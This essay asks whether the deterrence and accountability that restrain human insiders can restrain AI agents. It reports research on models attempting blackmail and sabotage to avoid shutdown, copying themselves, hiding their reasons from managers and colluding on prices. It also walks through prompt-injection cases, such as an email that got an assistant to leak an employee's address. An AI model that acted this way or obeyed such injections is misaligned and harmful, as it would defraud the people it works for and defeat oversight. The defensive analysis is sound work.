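# Deterrence and accountability that restrain human insiders but not AI agents

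## Why people who can be fooled are trusted with access, and whether agents can be

To get work done, an organisation has to give people access to valuable things such as bank accounts, customer records, buildings and computer systems. Managers know that any of these people may make a mistake, steal or be tricked, and they rely on precautions such as passwords, spending limits and second signatures to contain the damage. They also rely, mostly without thinking about it, on the people themselves. An employee who could do harm usually fears punishment, has a reputation to protect, has grown wary with experience, can ask a colleague, and may have to answer in person for what goes wrong.

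Organisations now give the same kinds of access to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Department of War runs AI models on its classified networks, and that staff who use its GenAI.mil platform, which has more than 1.3 million users, can build agents that work on its most sensitive unclassified data. Some security specialists think such an agent needs the same controls as any other fallible worker. Others reply that those controls were enough for people only because deterrence and accountability also restrained them.

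### What an agent is, and how an attacker takes one over

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of text. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or running code. An agent in an accounts office might read incoming invoices, match each one to an order and queue the payment. An instance is one running copy of the model working on one task. A company can run many instances of the same model at once, and each often starts with no memory of the other runs.

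The agent receives both its orders and its working material as text, which gives attackers an opening. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in something the agent will read, such as an email, web page or file, and that text makes the agent do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the technique as a kind of social engineering aimed at conversational AI and compares it to phishing, in which a fraudster's email poses as one from a bank or a colleague. A hijacked agent is one carrying out an attacker's instructions after such an injection.

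Fortune (2025) reported that an attacker could put commands on a web page in text invisible to people, and so get an agent to share its user's emails or empty a bank account. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, and several security researchers then showed that a few words in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could change what the agent did. That December the company conceded that this kind of attack, called prompt injection, was, like scams on the web, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

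The attacks have also become more like confidence tricks. Early ones could be as crude as an instruction added to a Wikipedia article, which models would often follow, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Newer models are harder to steer this way, and attackers have responded by adding a cover story. Outside researchers reported one such email to OpenAI in 2025. It opened like a colleague's friendly follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring, with a list of things to do. Further down, it claimed that the reader's "assistant tool" had full authorisation to look up an employee's profile, and asked the assistant to submit the employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. When testers asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a process for new employees, the attack worked half the time.

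### The disloyal, the careless and the deceived insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defining Insider Threats*, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, such as an employee, vendor or repair worker. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, use the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest adapting this definition to AI by replacing "person" with "entity". CISA's definition is better for comparing insiders with agents because it doesn't assume that anyone has betrayed trust.

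A disloyal insider knowingly abuses access, for gain or out of grievance. CISA mentions employees who want to get even after a missed promotion or a dismissal, and employees recruited by criminals. A careless insider does harm by neglect, such as holding a secure door open for a stranger or losing a storage device containing sensitive files. A deceived insider does harm because an outsider has fooled them.

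CISA has no separate category for deception and classes a click on a phishing link as an accident, along with a mistyped email address. There is good reason to separate the two, because deception involves an adversary who chooses the target and the story. *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits* (Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, 2014) points out that an employee who posts confidential data on a public site by mistake has not dealt with any outside party. In social engineering, an adversary manipulates people into harmful acts whose harm they do not see. The manipulator may pose as someone in authority, or create a technical fault and then offer to fix it. Greitzer and colleagues note that attackers learn which techniques work and change their methods accordingly. Because attackers adapt, an organisation cannot treat deception as a kind of error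 that occurs at a steady rate.

The relative frequency of the three kinds is hard to establish. The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), based on interviews with 8,750 practitioners in 354 organisations, attributes 53% of incidents to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to outsiders using stolen credentials, often obtained by phishing. DTEX, a security vendor, sponsored the study, and every organisation in it had already suffered at least one insider incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* gives the same percentages as shares of the money lost, and calls the last group "outsmarted" employees. By either measure, malicious insiders account for only about a quarter of the total. The categories fit deceived insiders badly, however, because a clerk whom a fraudster persuades to send a payment has had no credentials stolen.

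A hijacked agent is compromised in the same way as a deceived insider, by an outsider's false message rather than a bribe or a grievance. ("Deceived" here describes what the attacker does, and implies nothing about whether the agent has beliefs.) Afterwards, though, it behaves more like a disloyal insider. A deceived employee typically makes one mistake, such as a click or a payment, and otherwise goes on working for the employer. If the next request is stranger than the last, the employee may balk. A hijacked agent works towards the attacker's goal with whatever tools and access it has, and can take several steps in a row, as in the restructuring email, where the task was to find the employee's record, extract the details and send them out.

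This combination weakens the usual means of detection. According to Martin and Mercer, employers vet people for a criminal record, large debts, links with criminals and a pattern of suspicious travel. They find that the last three have no direct equivalent for an AI system. Testing an agent before it starts work can show how easily it falls for an injection, but not which emails it will receive or when.

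### The argument from human fallibility

The case for treating agents like employees is simple and has a good deal of force. It runs as follows.

1. People can be conned.
2. Organisations give people access anyway, under ordinary controls, and get by.
3. AI agents resemble people in this respect: outsiders can con them too.
4. So the controls that are enough for people will be enough for agents.

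There is plenty of evidence that people can be conned. The FBI's internet crime reporting centre, IC3, recorded $3 billion in losses in 2025 from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or a manager by email to divert a payment. Only investment fraud cost more. In the phishing experiments that Greitzer and colleagues reviewed, between 3% and 11% of recipients typically responded. In one study of 487 students at Indiana University, 72% did. Greitzer and colleagues suspect that a more sophisticated attack explains the difference. If so, the share of people who are fooled depends heavily on how good the deception is.

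Organisations manage despite insider incidents and continue to employ people. The Ponemon Institute puts the average annual cost of these incidents at $19.5 million for each organisation it studied.

The Decoder, a technology news site, called OpenAI's comparison of agents to people misleading, because social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical vulnerability. Invisible text on a web page supports this view, since it can steer an agent but cannot fool a human reader. The restructuring email counts against it, because a hurried member of staff might well have acted on it too. But the argument holds even if agents and people fail for different reasons, as long as the same controls can contain both kinds of failure.

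OpenAI makes this argument in its March 2026 post, using the example of a customer service worker who can give gift cards and refunds for late or damaged deliveries. The employer has to trust the worker to give refunds for the right reasons, but customers may lie, claim that an earlier refund never arrived, or make threats. The employer sets rules but expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes anyway, so it also has systems that cap refunds and flag suspicious emails. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to agents. It advises anyone who builds a model into an application to ask what controls a human agent should have in a similar situation, and to implement those. The company has also added technical countermeasures. It expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person does, but says such a model will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

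This is sound advice. A refund cap is an architectural limit, a rule that the surrounding system enforces no matter what the agent has been persuaded to believe. It works on a tired employee, a dishonest one and a hijacked agent alike. But OpenAI doesn't say how high to set the cap.

Pistillo and colleagues, three of whom work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reach a similar position. Their main concern, though, is misalignment, where a model pursues goals that its developer or deployer did not intend, so the agent they have in mind is more like a disloyal insider than a deceived one. They define insider risk as authorised access combined with actions that do damage, whether or not the insider means harm. Models in sensitive government work now have authorised access. As evidence of damaging actions, the memo cites experiments in which models resorted to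 blackmail and sabotage, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, and lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human insiders pose, but they caution that models may not behave the same way in ordinary use as in controlled, adversarial tests.

The word "functionally" limits the claim to what an insider can reach and what harm can follow. The definition doesn't cover what might make an insider hold back, and the memo's recommendations, which adapt existing measures for people to AI, have the same gap. Vetting becomes adversarial testing before deployment, and monitoring of staff becomes monitoring of models. American agencies also engage employees who seem to be heading toward a damaging act and try to turn them around before they commit it, but the memo recommends nothing similar for AI models.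 It relies on control measures and rules for withdrawing a model's access.

Official guidance has been slow to take up either position. Most US definitions of an insider refer to "a person" or to "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues argue that this leaves AI models outside programmes that already cover staff, so models may pose the greater risk. In September 2026, CISA published a new edition of its guide to insider threats, the first since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the guide covers criminals' use of AI to deceive employees, but not agents as insiders.

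### Controls designed for people who are already restrained

The main objection to the argument accepts that people and agents can both be conned, and that organisations get by with people. It denies that organisations can therefore trust agents with access, because controls on people are designed for people who are already restrained. A restraint here is anything that makes a person hold back from a harmful act they are able to do, or check first.

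Suppose the shop in OpenAI's example lets each worker refund up to £100 without approval. That limit is reasonable partly because a worker who gave £100 to every caller would soon be fired. The worker would also get suspicious when the tenth caller told the same story, and could always put a caller on hold to ask a supervisor. Only the £100 cap is written down. If the shop gives an agent the same cap without the other safeguards, only the cap limits the losses, and £100 may be far too much.

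The objection rests on five restraints. People fear punishment because they expect to lose their job, money or liberty if caught. They protect their reputation because colleagues and future employers will remember what they did. Experience helps them notice odd requests, because they have seen many ordinary ones and perhaps a few false ones. Before acting, they can check a request with a colleague who has not been listening to the fraudster. They are also personally liable, so the law or a professional body can hold them responsible for an act and sometimes make them pay for it.

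All five bear on accountability, which means being identifiable, having to answer for an act, and being open to sanction or correction for it. The best-known statement that computers lack it is on a typed page, supposedly from an internal IBM training course in 1979. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a Twitter post of February 2017 by someone who later said that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. By one account, the page had been found among a father's work papers. IBM's corporate archivist searched several times and could not find it, but this proves little, since branch offices commonly produced material that nobody archived. The page is poor evidence of what IBM taught in 1979, so its argument has to be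 judged on its merits.

That argument is also too hasty, because the manager who handed the decision to the computer can still be held to account. Martin and Mercer more carefully write that people can be held accountable "in theory, if not always in practice", but that it is unclear whether an AI system could be in any meaningful sense, and there is no agreement on who should answer in its place. They also cite an experiment that shows how an incentive that works on people can fail to work on a model. The model made a stock trade on an insider tip although it had information that management disapproved, and then hid its reasons from its manager. Martin and Mercer observe that most employees would see that they should do what management wants if they hope to keep their jobs, but that this was not obvious to the model.

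OpenAI has said it wants users to be able to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague or friend. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, replied that he would let a trusted friend use a browser logged in to his accounts only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust, and that an AI system cannot be held accountable in the same way.

The objection could be wrong in two ways. The five restraints may have less effect on people than the objection implies, in which case the formal controls already provided most of the protection and can do so for agents as well. Or agents may have working equivalents of the restraints, through their training or through the liability of the companies that develop and deploy them. Deception makes the first possibility a serious one. A thief knows the act is wrong and can weigh the likely punishment against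 the gain. A deceived employee believes the request is genuine, so fear of punishment can help only indirectly, by making the employee check things that look fine.

### An email to the accounts clerk

Accounts offices regularly face this problem. In December 2024 a fraudster posing as an employee of one of Baltimore's suppliers sent the city's accounts payable department a false contact form, and a city employee approved it despite errors in it (Security Affairs, *Fraudster stole over $1.5 million from city of Baltimore*). The fraudster then tried repeatedly to change the supplier's bank details, and in January 2025 submitted a fake voided cheque as proof of the new account. Two more employees approved the change without verifying the documents. The city paid out $1.52 million and recovered $721,236 of it (CBS News, *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general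 finds*).

A simpler version of the case is useful for comparing a person with an agent. A clerk in a company's accounts office receives an email in the name of a supplier that the company pays every month. The sender writes that the supplier has changed banks and asks for Friday's payment to go to the new account. A letter with the details is attached. The clerk has the authority to make the change, but several things might make her stop.

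| What might make the clerk stop | The restraint it belongs to |
|---|---|
| She knows that a colleague lost his job after approving a change like this without checking it. | Fear of punishment |
| She does not want to become known as the clerk who paid a thief, or to explain it to a supplier she has dealt with for years. | Reputation |
| The supplier's bookkeeper usually telephones about such things and has never been in a hurry, and last spring a similar email turned out to be false. | Suspicion learned from experience |
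| She mentions it to the colleague opposite, who spoke to the supplier on Monday and heard nothing about a new bank. | Asking a colleague before acting |
| Her name goes on the approval, and she may have to answer for it herself. | Personal liability |

The company may also require clerks to ring the supplier, on the number already on file, before they change any bank details. That control works only if the clerk makes the call, and on a busy Friday whether she does may depend on the restraints in the table. If the payment system blocks transfers to a new account until a second person has confirmed the account, that control does not depend on her in the same way.

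The Baltimore case shows that the restraints can do little against a patient fraudster. Three employees let the requests through, though all presumably had jobs and reputations to lose. The inspector general faulted the department for lacking safeguards to verify supplier information. City officials told The Baltimore Banner that the employees had broken no policy and that the fraudster had supplied all the documents the city required. The receiving bank raised the alarm after noticing that the account holder's name did not match the company the payment was meant for.

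Now suppose the company gives the clerk's job to an agent, with the same authority and the same rule about ringing the supplier. The instance that opens the email can edit the supplier's record and queue Friday's payment. Unless the company has arranged otherwise, the instance has no record of how the bookkeeper usually gets in touch, or of the identical email another instance handled an hour earlier. It can ask a colleague only if someone has built a channel for doing so. It receives both the rule and the email as text, and the fraudster can add a line to the email saying that the assistant is fully authorised to make the change and that the supplier has already confirmed it by telephone.

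## Fear of punishment

A clerk who receives an email about a new bank account may hesitate because she remembers a colleague who lost his job. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker worked out how the prospect of punishment should affect a rational person. *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) describes his theory as treating offenders as people with ordinary motives who face different benefits and costs from everyone else. Becker was writing about criminals, but the same reasoning shows why fear makes an honest clerk careful.

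### When theft pays, and when a phone call does

According to Becker, a person commits an offence when the gain is greater than the expected cost of punishment. If g is the gain, p the probability of a sanction and c what the sanction would cost the offender, the condition is:

g > p × c

Suppose the clerk could steal £20,000 by inventing a supplier. She thinks she has a 0.3 probability of being caught, which would cost her £200,000 in lost earnings, legal fees and repayment. The expected cost is 0.3 × £200,000 = £60,000, three times the gain, so the theft is not worthwhile. It would be worthwhile if she put the probability below 0.1. Deterrence depends on her own estimate, so an employer who quietly catches every thief deters nobody until the staff hear about it.

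In the formula, a harsh but unlikely punishment can deter as much as a mild but likely one. If the probability of detection falls to 0.15 and the cost rises to £400,000, the expected cost is still £60,000. Nerantzi and Sartor note that economists in Becker's tradition therefore think heavier sanctions can make up for less detection.

Most clerks never think of stealing, but the threat of punishment still gives them a reason to check for fraud. Suppose that ringing the supplier to check an email takes £5 worth of the clerk's time. There is a 0.5% chance that the email is false, and if she pays a fraudster, the blame will cost her £20,000 through a lost promotion or a lost job. Skipping the call then has an expected cost of 0.005 × £20,000 = £100, twenty times the cost of making it. The call is worth making as long as she thinks the chance of fraud is above 1 in 4,000.

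The fraudster tries to lower the clerk's estimate of the chance of fraud below that figure. A correct logo, a familiar invoice number and a plausible reason for the change all reduce it, and a clerk who feels certain that the email is genuine has no reason to fear paying a thief.

Her employer can avoid this problem by punishing the skipped call rather than the lost money. If a manager checks one change in fifty, and a reprimand for a missing call would cost her £1,000, the expected cost of skipping it is £20, so she should ring even when she has no doubts. This works only if a rule requires the call and somebody checks that she made it. According to Baltimore city officials, the employees who let the fraud through there had broken no policy, so they had no such punishment to fear.

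### What sanctions do to people's behaviour

Real people do not follow the formula closely. Nerantzi and Sartor list the objections from behavioural research: potential offenders have imperfect information, do not weigh costs and benefits rationally, and often think the advantages of an offence outweigh the prospect of punishment.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more reliably than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that making long prison sentences longer deters anyone. This counts against treating the probability and severity of punishment as interchangeable. It also suggests that regular checks in the accounts office would deter staff more than a frightening clause in the employment contract.

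D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), in *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, surveyed 269 computer users in eight companies about their intentions to misuse company systems. Users who expected severe sanctions were less inclined to misuse them, and severity mattered more than certainty, whereas Nagin concluded the opposite. The effect varied with the respondents' moral commitment. But the survey measured what people said they would do, and conscientious employees may both avoid misuse and assume that the company punishes it heavily, even if fear of punishment isn't what restrains them.

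Trang and Brendel (2019) pooled earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*. They found that sanctions affected whether employees broke security rules, but that deterrence theory predicted behaviour better when the violation was malicious. This makes sense because an employee who plans to sell customer records can weigh the gain against the punishment, while one who holds a door open for a stranger is hardly weighing consequences. The deceived clerk is even less likely to weigh them, because she thinks she is doing her job. Fear of punishment therefore probably restrains her only modestly, and much of its effect depends on whether her employer enforces the checks.

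### Threats in the prompt

The simplest way to imitate fear of punishment in an agent is to write a threat into its prompt, the text that gives it its instructions. Some chatbot users are convinced this works, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better under threat. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on five models from Google and OpenAI in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*. They used 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, and asked each model every question 25 times with a plain baseline prompt and 25 times with each of eight variations. Some variations threatened to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to HR. Another included an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Others offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars.

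Neither threats nor tips made a meaningful difference overall. Testing five models under eight conditions gave forty comparisons with the baseline for each set of questions. Five were statistically significant on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions. Chance would produce about two in each set, but the effects were mostly small and some were negative. On single questions, a prompt could raise accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points or lower it by 35, and there was no way to predict which. Both Gemini models did much worse on the engineering questions after the shutdown email, because they responded to the email instead of answering.

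Exam accuracy is a poor test of deterrence because fear of blame gets a clerk to make a call she would otherwise have skipped, but it doesn't teach her accountancy. A better experiment gives a model a rule it can follow and a reason to break it, then varies the risk of punishment.

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023, the simulation that Martin and Mercer cite, in which GPT-4 traded shares on an insider tip. GPT-4 made the illegal trade less often when the prompt made detection seem more likely. The model is long out of date, but the result shows that a language model's behaviour can depend on a stated risk of detection.

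### Fines in simulated markets

More recent experiments use markets, where an agent's goal is profit, which researchers can measure and a fine can reduce. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) simulated a market with two sellers over 300 rounds. Each seller left its pricing to an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1. In every round, each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profit, set a new price, and wrote notes for the next round. The agents could not message each other, and nobody told them to collude. Earlier, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had found that GPT-4 agents in such a market soon set prices above the competitive level.

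Garra measured this with a collusion index. Its value is 0 at the competitive price, where neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, and 1 at the price that a monopolist controlling both sellers would charge:

index = (average price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

The competitive price was 1.473 and the monopoly price was 1.925. The table shows results from the last 50 rounds for agents prompted to avoid anything that would undermine profitability.

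| Condition | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Prompt warns that the market is monitored | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Regulator deducts a penalty from profit | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |

The warning removed more than half of the excess over the competitive price, and the penalty removed most of it. The penalty worked much like Becker's formula. In each round the regulator set a probability of detection based on the average price, multiplied it by the seller's accumulated overcharge, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. Garra calls the estimates exploratory, since they come from one model and seven runs per condition.

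The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to influence agents with sanctions, but it isn't quite deterrence, which requires the agent to expect the sanction. Garra did not tell the agents how the penalty worked, and a search of their notes for words such as "penalty" and "fine" turned up no clear evidence that they had noticed a regulator. They had 300 rounds to discover that high prices earned less. An accounts agent that opens one email and queues one payment has no such chance to learn, because the fraud comes to light after the instance has finished.

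Results elsewhere are weaker. In an experiment for *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model acted as a warden and fined the competing firms. The fines generally reduced collusion only slightly, and under some prompts not at all. They amounted to a few percent of overall profit, so the firms may have colluded because it was still profitable, as Becker's condition would predict. The paper notes that Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found larger improvements in a different market game. In both experiments, profits stayed above the competitive level.

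Fish and colleagues also showed that an expected punishment can change an agent's behavior, though for the worse. Garra recounts that their agents' notes often expressed concern about price wars, in which a competitor answers a price cut with cuts of its own. When the researchers rewound some simulations, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and ran them again, prices were significantly higher. Anyone who can write to an agent's notes can therefore influence its choices by adding a feared consequence.

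### Penalties in training, and shutdown

Training provides a more durable penalty. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that poorly scored behaviour becomes less likely. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare this to scolding a puppy that urinates indoors. The owner hopes it will learn to go outside, but it may learn only to avoid the living room and use the bedroom instead. A model can likewise learn a narrower rule than its developer intended.

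Even when training penalties teach an agent the right lesson, they work differently from the threat of dismissal. The clerk expects to be punished if she pays the wrong account, whereas the agent's penalties came before it started work. They shaped how it tends to respond to such an email, much as upbringing and habit shape a person, and its actions today need not lead to further penalties. Developers also train models to be more resistant to injections, which is closer to teaching suspicion than fear.

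Shutdown looks more like a real sanction. Arbel and colleagues explain that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. They cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. But the threat would do little to deter the accounts agent, whose instance will stop running in a few minutes whatever it does with the email. It might do more to deter an agent that runs for months, but such an agent would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

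Employers who rely on the threat of dismissal want it to matter to employees, but at least one AI developer has tried to make shutdown matter less to its models. According to Arbel and colleagues, Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), partly because models that try to avoid shutdown pose safety risks.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues more broadly that enforcement against agents is very difficult. He divides the sanctions that people face into termination, legal penalties such as fines and prison, and informal sanctions such as stigma. Terminating an agent may be impractical where a business depends on it. Fines and prison would not obviously deter an agent that does not, by default, value money or freedom. Developers could try to give agents such values, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points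 out that an agent with an interest in its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. Developers would then be creating the same conflict that agency law tries to solve in people.

Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem. An incentive can counter a chief executive's motive to enrich himself at the shareholders' expense. But a penalty won't give an agent the competence it lacks when it misinforms a customer about company policy in a situation that is new to it, or when it cannot tell a fraudster's email from a supplier's. People also fail through incompetence, but fear still helps them by making them ask or check when they are unsure. Kolt's point therefore applies best to an agent that doesn't recognize when it is unsure.

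Some proposed sanctions for agents are in effect limits on what agents can do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests rejecting an agent's collusive outputs, making it try again under stricter constraints, giving it fewer high-value transactions or restricting its access to other agents, with heavier measures for repeat offences. These measures can protect people even if the prospect of them doesn't deter the agent.

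### A penalty without fear

Nerantzi and Sartor are more optimistic than Kolt. They discuss what they call hard AI crime, in which an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no human is criminally responsible. Their example is a trading agent that is instructed to maximise profit and discovers that it can make money by spoofing, which means placing large orders while intending to cancel them before they go through. Nobody told the agent to spoof, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen that it would.

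Nerantzi and Sartor think the law should ask how to prevent a criminal act by an AI agent. They see little use in the usual question of who is to blame, because the agent lacks the moral capacities that criminal law requires and its makers lack a guilty mind. Becker's theory has always been hard to apply to people, who are often irrational and whom it seems wrong to use as mere instruments of deterrence. Hegel complained that punishing people only to deter them treats them like dogs threatened with a stick. Neither difficulty arises for what Nerantzi and Sartor call *machina economica*, a machine that has a utility function (a rule that scores possible outcomes) and picks the action with the highest expected score. Such a machine has no moral rights that deterrence could violate, and it will factor a sanction into its choice. Following the jurist Richard Posner, they would set the sanction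 high enough to cancel any gain from the crime.

The argument is sound for a machine of that kind, but it is less clear whether it applies to agents built on language models. In Garra's market, two prompts with instructions to maximise long-run profit had very different results, although the available profit was the same. With the prompt already described, the index was 0.569. With another, which included the statement that lower prices usually sell more, it was −0.166, below the competitive level. Repeated competition can settle at more than one price, so this doesn't prove that the agents were irrational, but it suggests that wording affects them in ways that it would not affect a calculation of costs and benefits.

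Legal scholars also disagree about what should follow. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* accepts that punishing AI could deter, but rejects it overall because of the costs and the radical legal changes required. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law compares AI agents to children, who may act intentionally and yet not deserve punishment. It proposes building a deterrence formula into agents and punishing only the people who fail to include it or who delegate to agents carelessly.

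Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that a sanction can deter an AI agent even if the agent fears nothing. The sanction only has to get in the way of the agent's goal, and the agent has to know about it. Agents already adapt to obstacles. If their hardware is too slow, for example, they may move the work elsewhere. Even bacteria turn away from toxins. A legal penalty is another obstacle, and a competent agent will take it into account whether or not it has any feelings about it.

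Arbel and colleagues also explain why sanctions on people alone would not be enough. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, it would be perverse for the law to hold only Wal-Mart liable, because the employee knows what he is planning and can prevent it by not doing it. An AI agent is in a similar position when its owner cannot watch its every step. To make sanctions on agents effective, they propose that agents run legal entities that own assets. The sanction must also reach the right agent, which is difficult when agents are easy to copy.

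Fear is probably unnecessary for deterrence. Garra's agents responded to a penalty without any sign that they knew of it, let alone feared it. But the argument that deterrence works without fear assumes that the agent has the same goal when it acts as when it learned of the sanction, and a prompt injection can change the goal in between.

### When the attacker sets the goal

Suppose the company warns its accounts agent that it will lose access to the payment system if it pays a false supplier. While the agent is doing the company's work, this warning meets the conditions that Arbel and colleagues set. The agent's task is to get suppliers paid, losing access would prevent that, and the agent has read the warning. It may need the warning less than the clerk does. A phone call takes up part of her Friday afternoon, but the agent has no free time to lose, so a plain instruction to make the call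 may be enough.

Then the fraudster's email arrives with an injected instruction to send Friday's payment to the new account. If the agent adopts that as its task, the company's threat to cut off its access next week no longer deters it, because the money will have gone by then. The company can thwart the new goal only by stopping the payment, and a payment system that does so protects the company without any threat.

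Some injections give the agent false information without changing its task. The email might claim that the supplier has already confirmed the new account by telephone. The agent is still working for the company and the penalty still counts, but if it accepts the claim, the probability of paying a fraudster, and therefore the expected penalty, will seem close to zero. A deceived clerk is in much the same position, though she may still call the supplier because she would get a reprimand for skipping the call. A company can also require its agent to call, but the clerk knows whether she has made the call, while an agent instance with no memory of other runs may be unable to rule out that another instance made it.

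The attacker can also make threats. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes an experiment that tested whether pressure would make selling agents more inclined to collude. The agents received a message, like one a fraudster might send, that appeared to come from the chief executive and said they would be "decommissioned" unless they kept up healthy profit margins. In another version, an overseer agent looked for collusion in the sellers' messages and punished it by limiting every seller to messages of five characters or fewer. An accounts agent could face both kinds of pressure at once if the company penalized it for paying wrongly and a fraudster threatened it by email for not paying by noon.

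Fraudsters also threaten people, by posing as an impatient director. But a clerk has learned about dismissal and prison from her contract, her colleagues and the news, and the fraudster cannot edit any of these. An AI agent receives both the company's warning and the fraudster's threat as text, and has to work out which to heed. An agent that always got this right would be very hard to hijack, so a company's warning in the prompt is most reliable for agents that already resist the injection.

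### Correction after the act

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley rejects the claim on the supposed IBM page altogether. He imagines employers treating staff as they treat software. One kills Bill for being slightly slow and replaces him with someone who does each task half a second faster. Another performs brain surgery on Martha because she keeps getting a topic wrong. A third finds that a few of its 20 million representatives have given terrible advice, and replaces all 20 million. Masley argues that this would be evil but would change behaviour far more effectively than disapproval does, and that companies do the equivalent to computers all the time. He sees social punishment as only a means to better behaviour, and a clumsy one.

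He takes driverless cars as an example. He estimates that human drivers probably run over 75 to 150 times as many animals as Waymo's cars do over the same distance, and many of those drivers leave before anyone sees the number plate. A Waymo car has the company's name on it and cameras all around, and the company can reprogram it.

Masley is right about correction. Firing one clerk teaches the others only by example, and they may forget it, whereas a developer can change a model once and deploy the new version everywhere. Fear can also lead people to hide their mistakes. Software can log everything an agent does, which helps even if the agent misrepresents its reasons, as the model in the insider-trading simulation did.

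But correction comes after the act, whereas a clerk's fear of punishment, if it works at all, works before the money leaves. A company that replaces its accounts agent on Monday has already lost Friday's payment and may not get it back. Baltimore recovered less than half of its money. The delay matters little for small, frequent errors such as misfiled invoices, which a company can learn from, but it matters a great deal when a single mistake can be very expensive.

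Correction also depends on someone noticing the error. Kolt warns that capable agents will be costly to monitor, especially if they work at superhuman speed and scale, and that some of their decisions will be hard to judge even afterwards. A fraudster who finds wording that works can use it to get payments from many instances of the agent before anyone checks the records.

The comparison with cars also leaves out the adversary. Unlike cats in the path of a Waymo, fraudsters study their target and change their approach, as Greitzer and colleagues observed of attacks on people, so a fix for one deceptive email may not stop the next. The company that uses the agent can change the agent's instructions, restrict its access or switch to another model, but it often has to rely on the developer for retraining.

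### Obeying from conviction

Deterrence may matter less than it seems, because most people follow most rules without thinking about punishment. In *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler reported from interviews in Chicago that people's compliance was more closely related to how legitimate they thought the law was than to whether they expected punishment. D'Arcy and colleagues' finding that moral commitment changes the effect of sanctions is consistent with this. If people comply mainly out of conviction, a model trained to have something like it might not need to fear punishment.

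*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts two ways of thinking about law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a bad man would, caring only about what will happen to him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that in a well-functioning legal system people take an "internal point of view". They use rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct, and follow them even when they expect no sanction.

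Kolt doubts that sanctions designed for Holmes's bad man would work on AI agents. Developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that cost them business, people may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves, and the threat of sanctions may not deter the agents anyway. An agent with Hart's internal point of view would comply without sanctions and might respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. Kolt cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to make the maximum profit legally. Schneier expects it to find new loopholes, some of them beyond human understanding. Penalties for breaking the law would not stop the system from using these loopholes.

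Kolt considers it an open question whether anyone can train such a commitment. Getting agents to follow their users' instructions reliably is already hard, and agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a test without achieving what the test was meant to measure. A model could therefore look dutiful in testing but behave differently in a situation the tests did not cover, and a fraudster targeting the accounts office could create such a situation.

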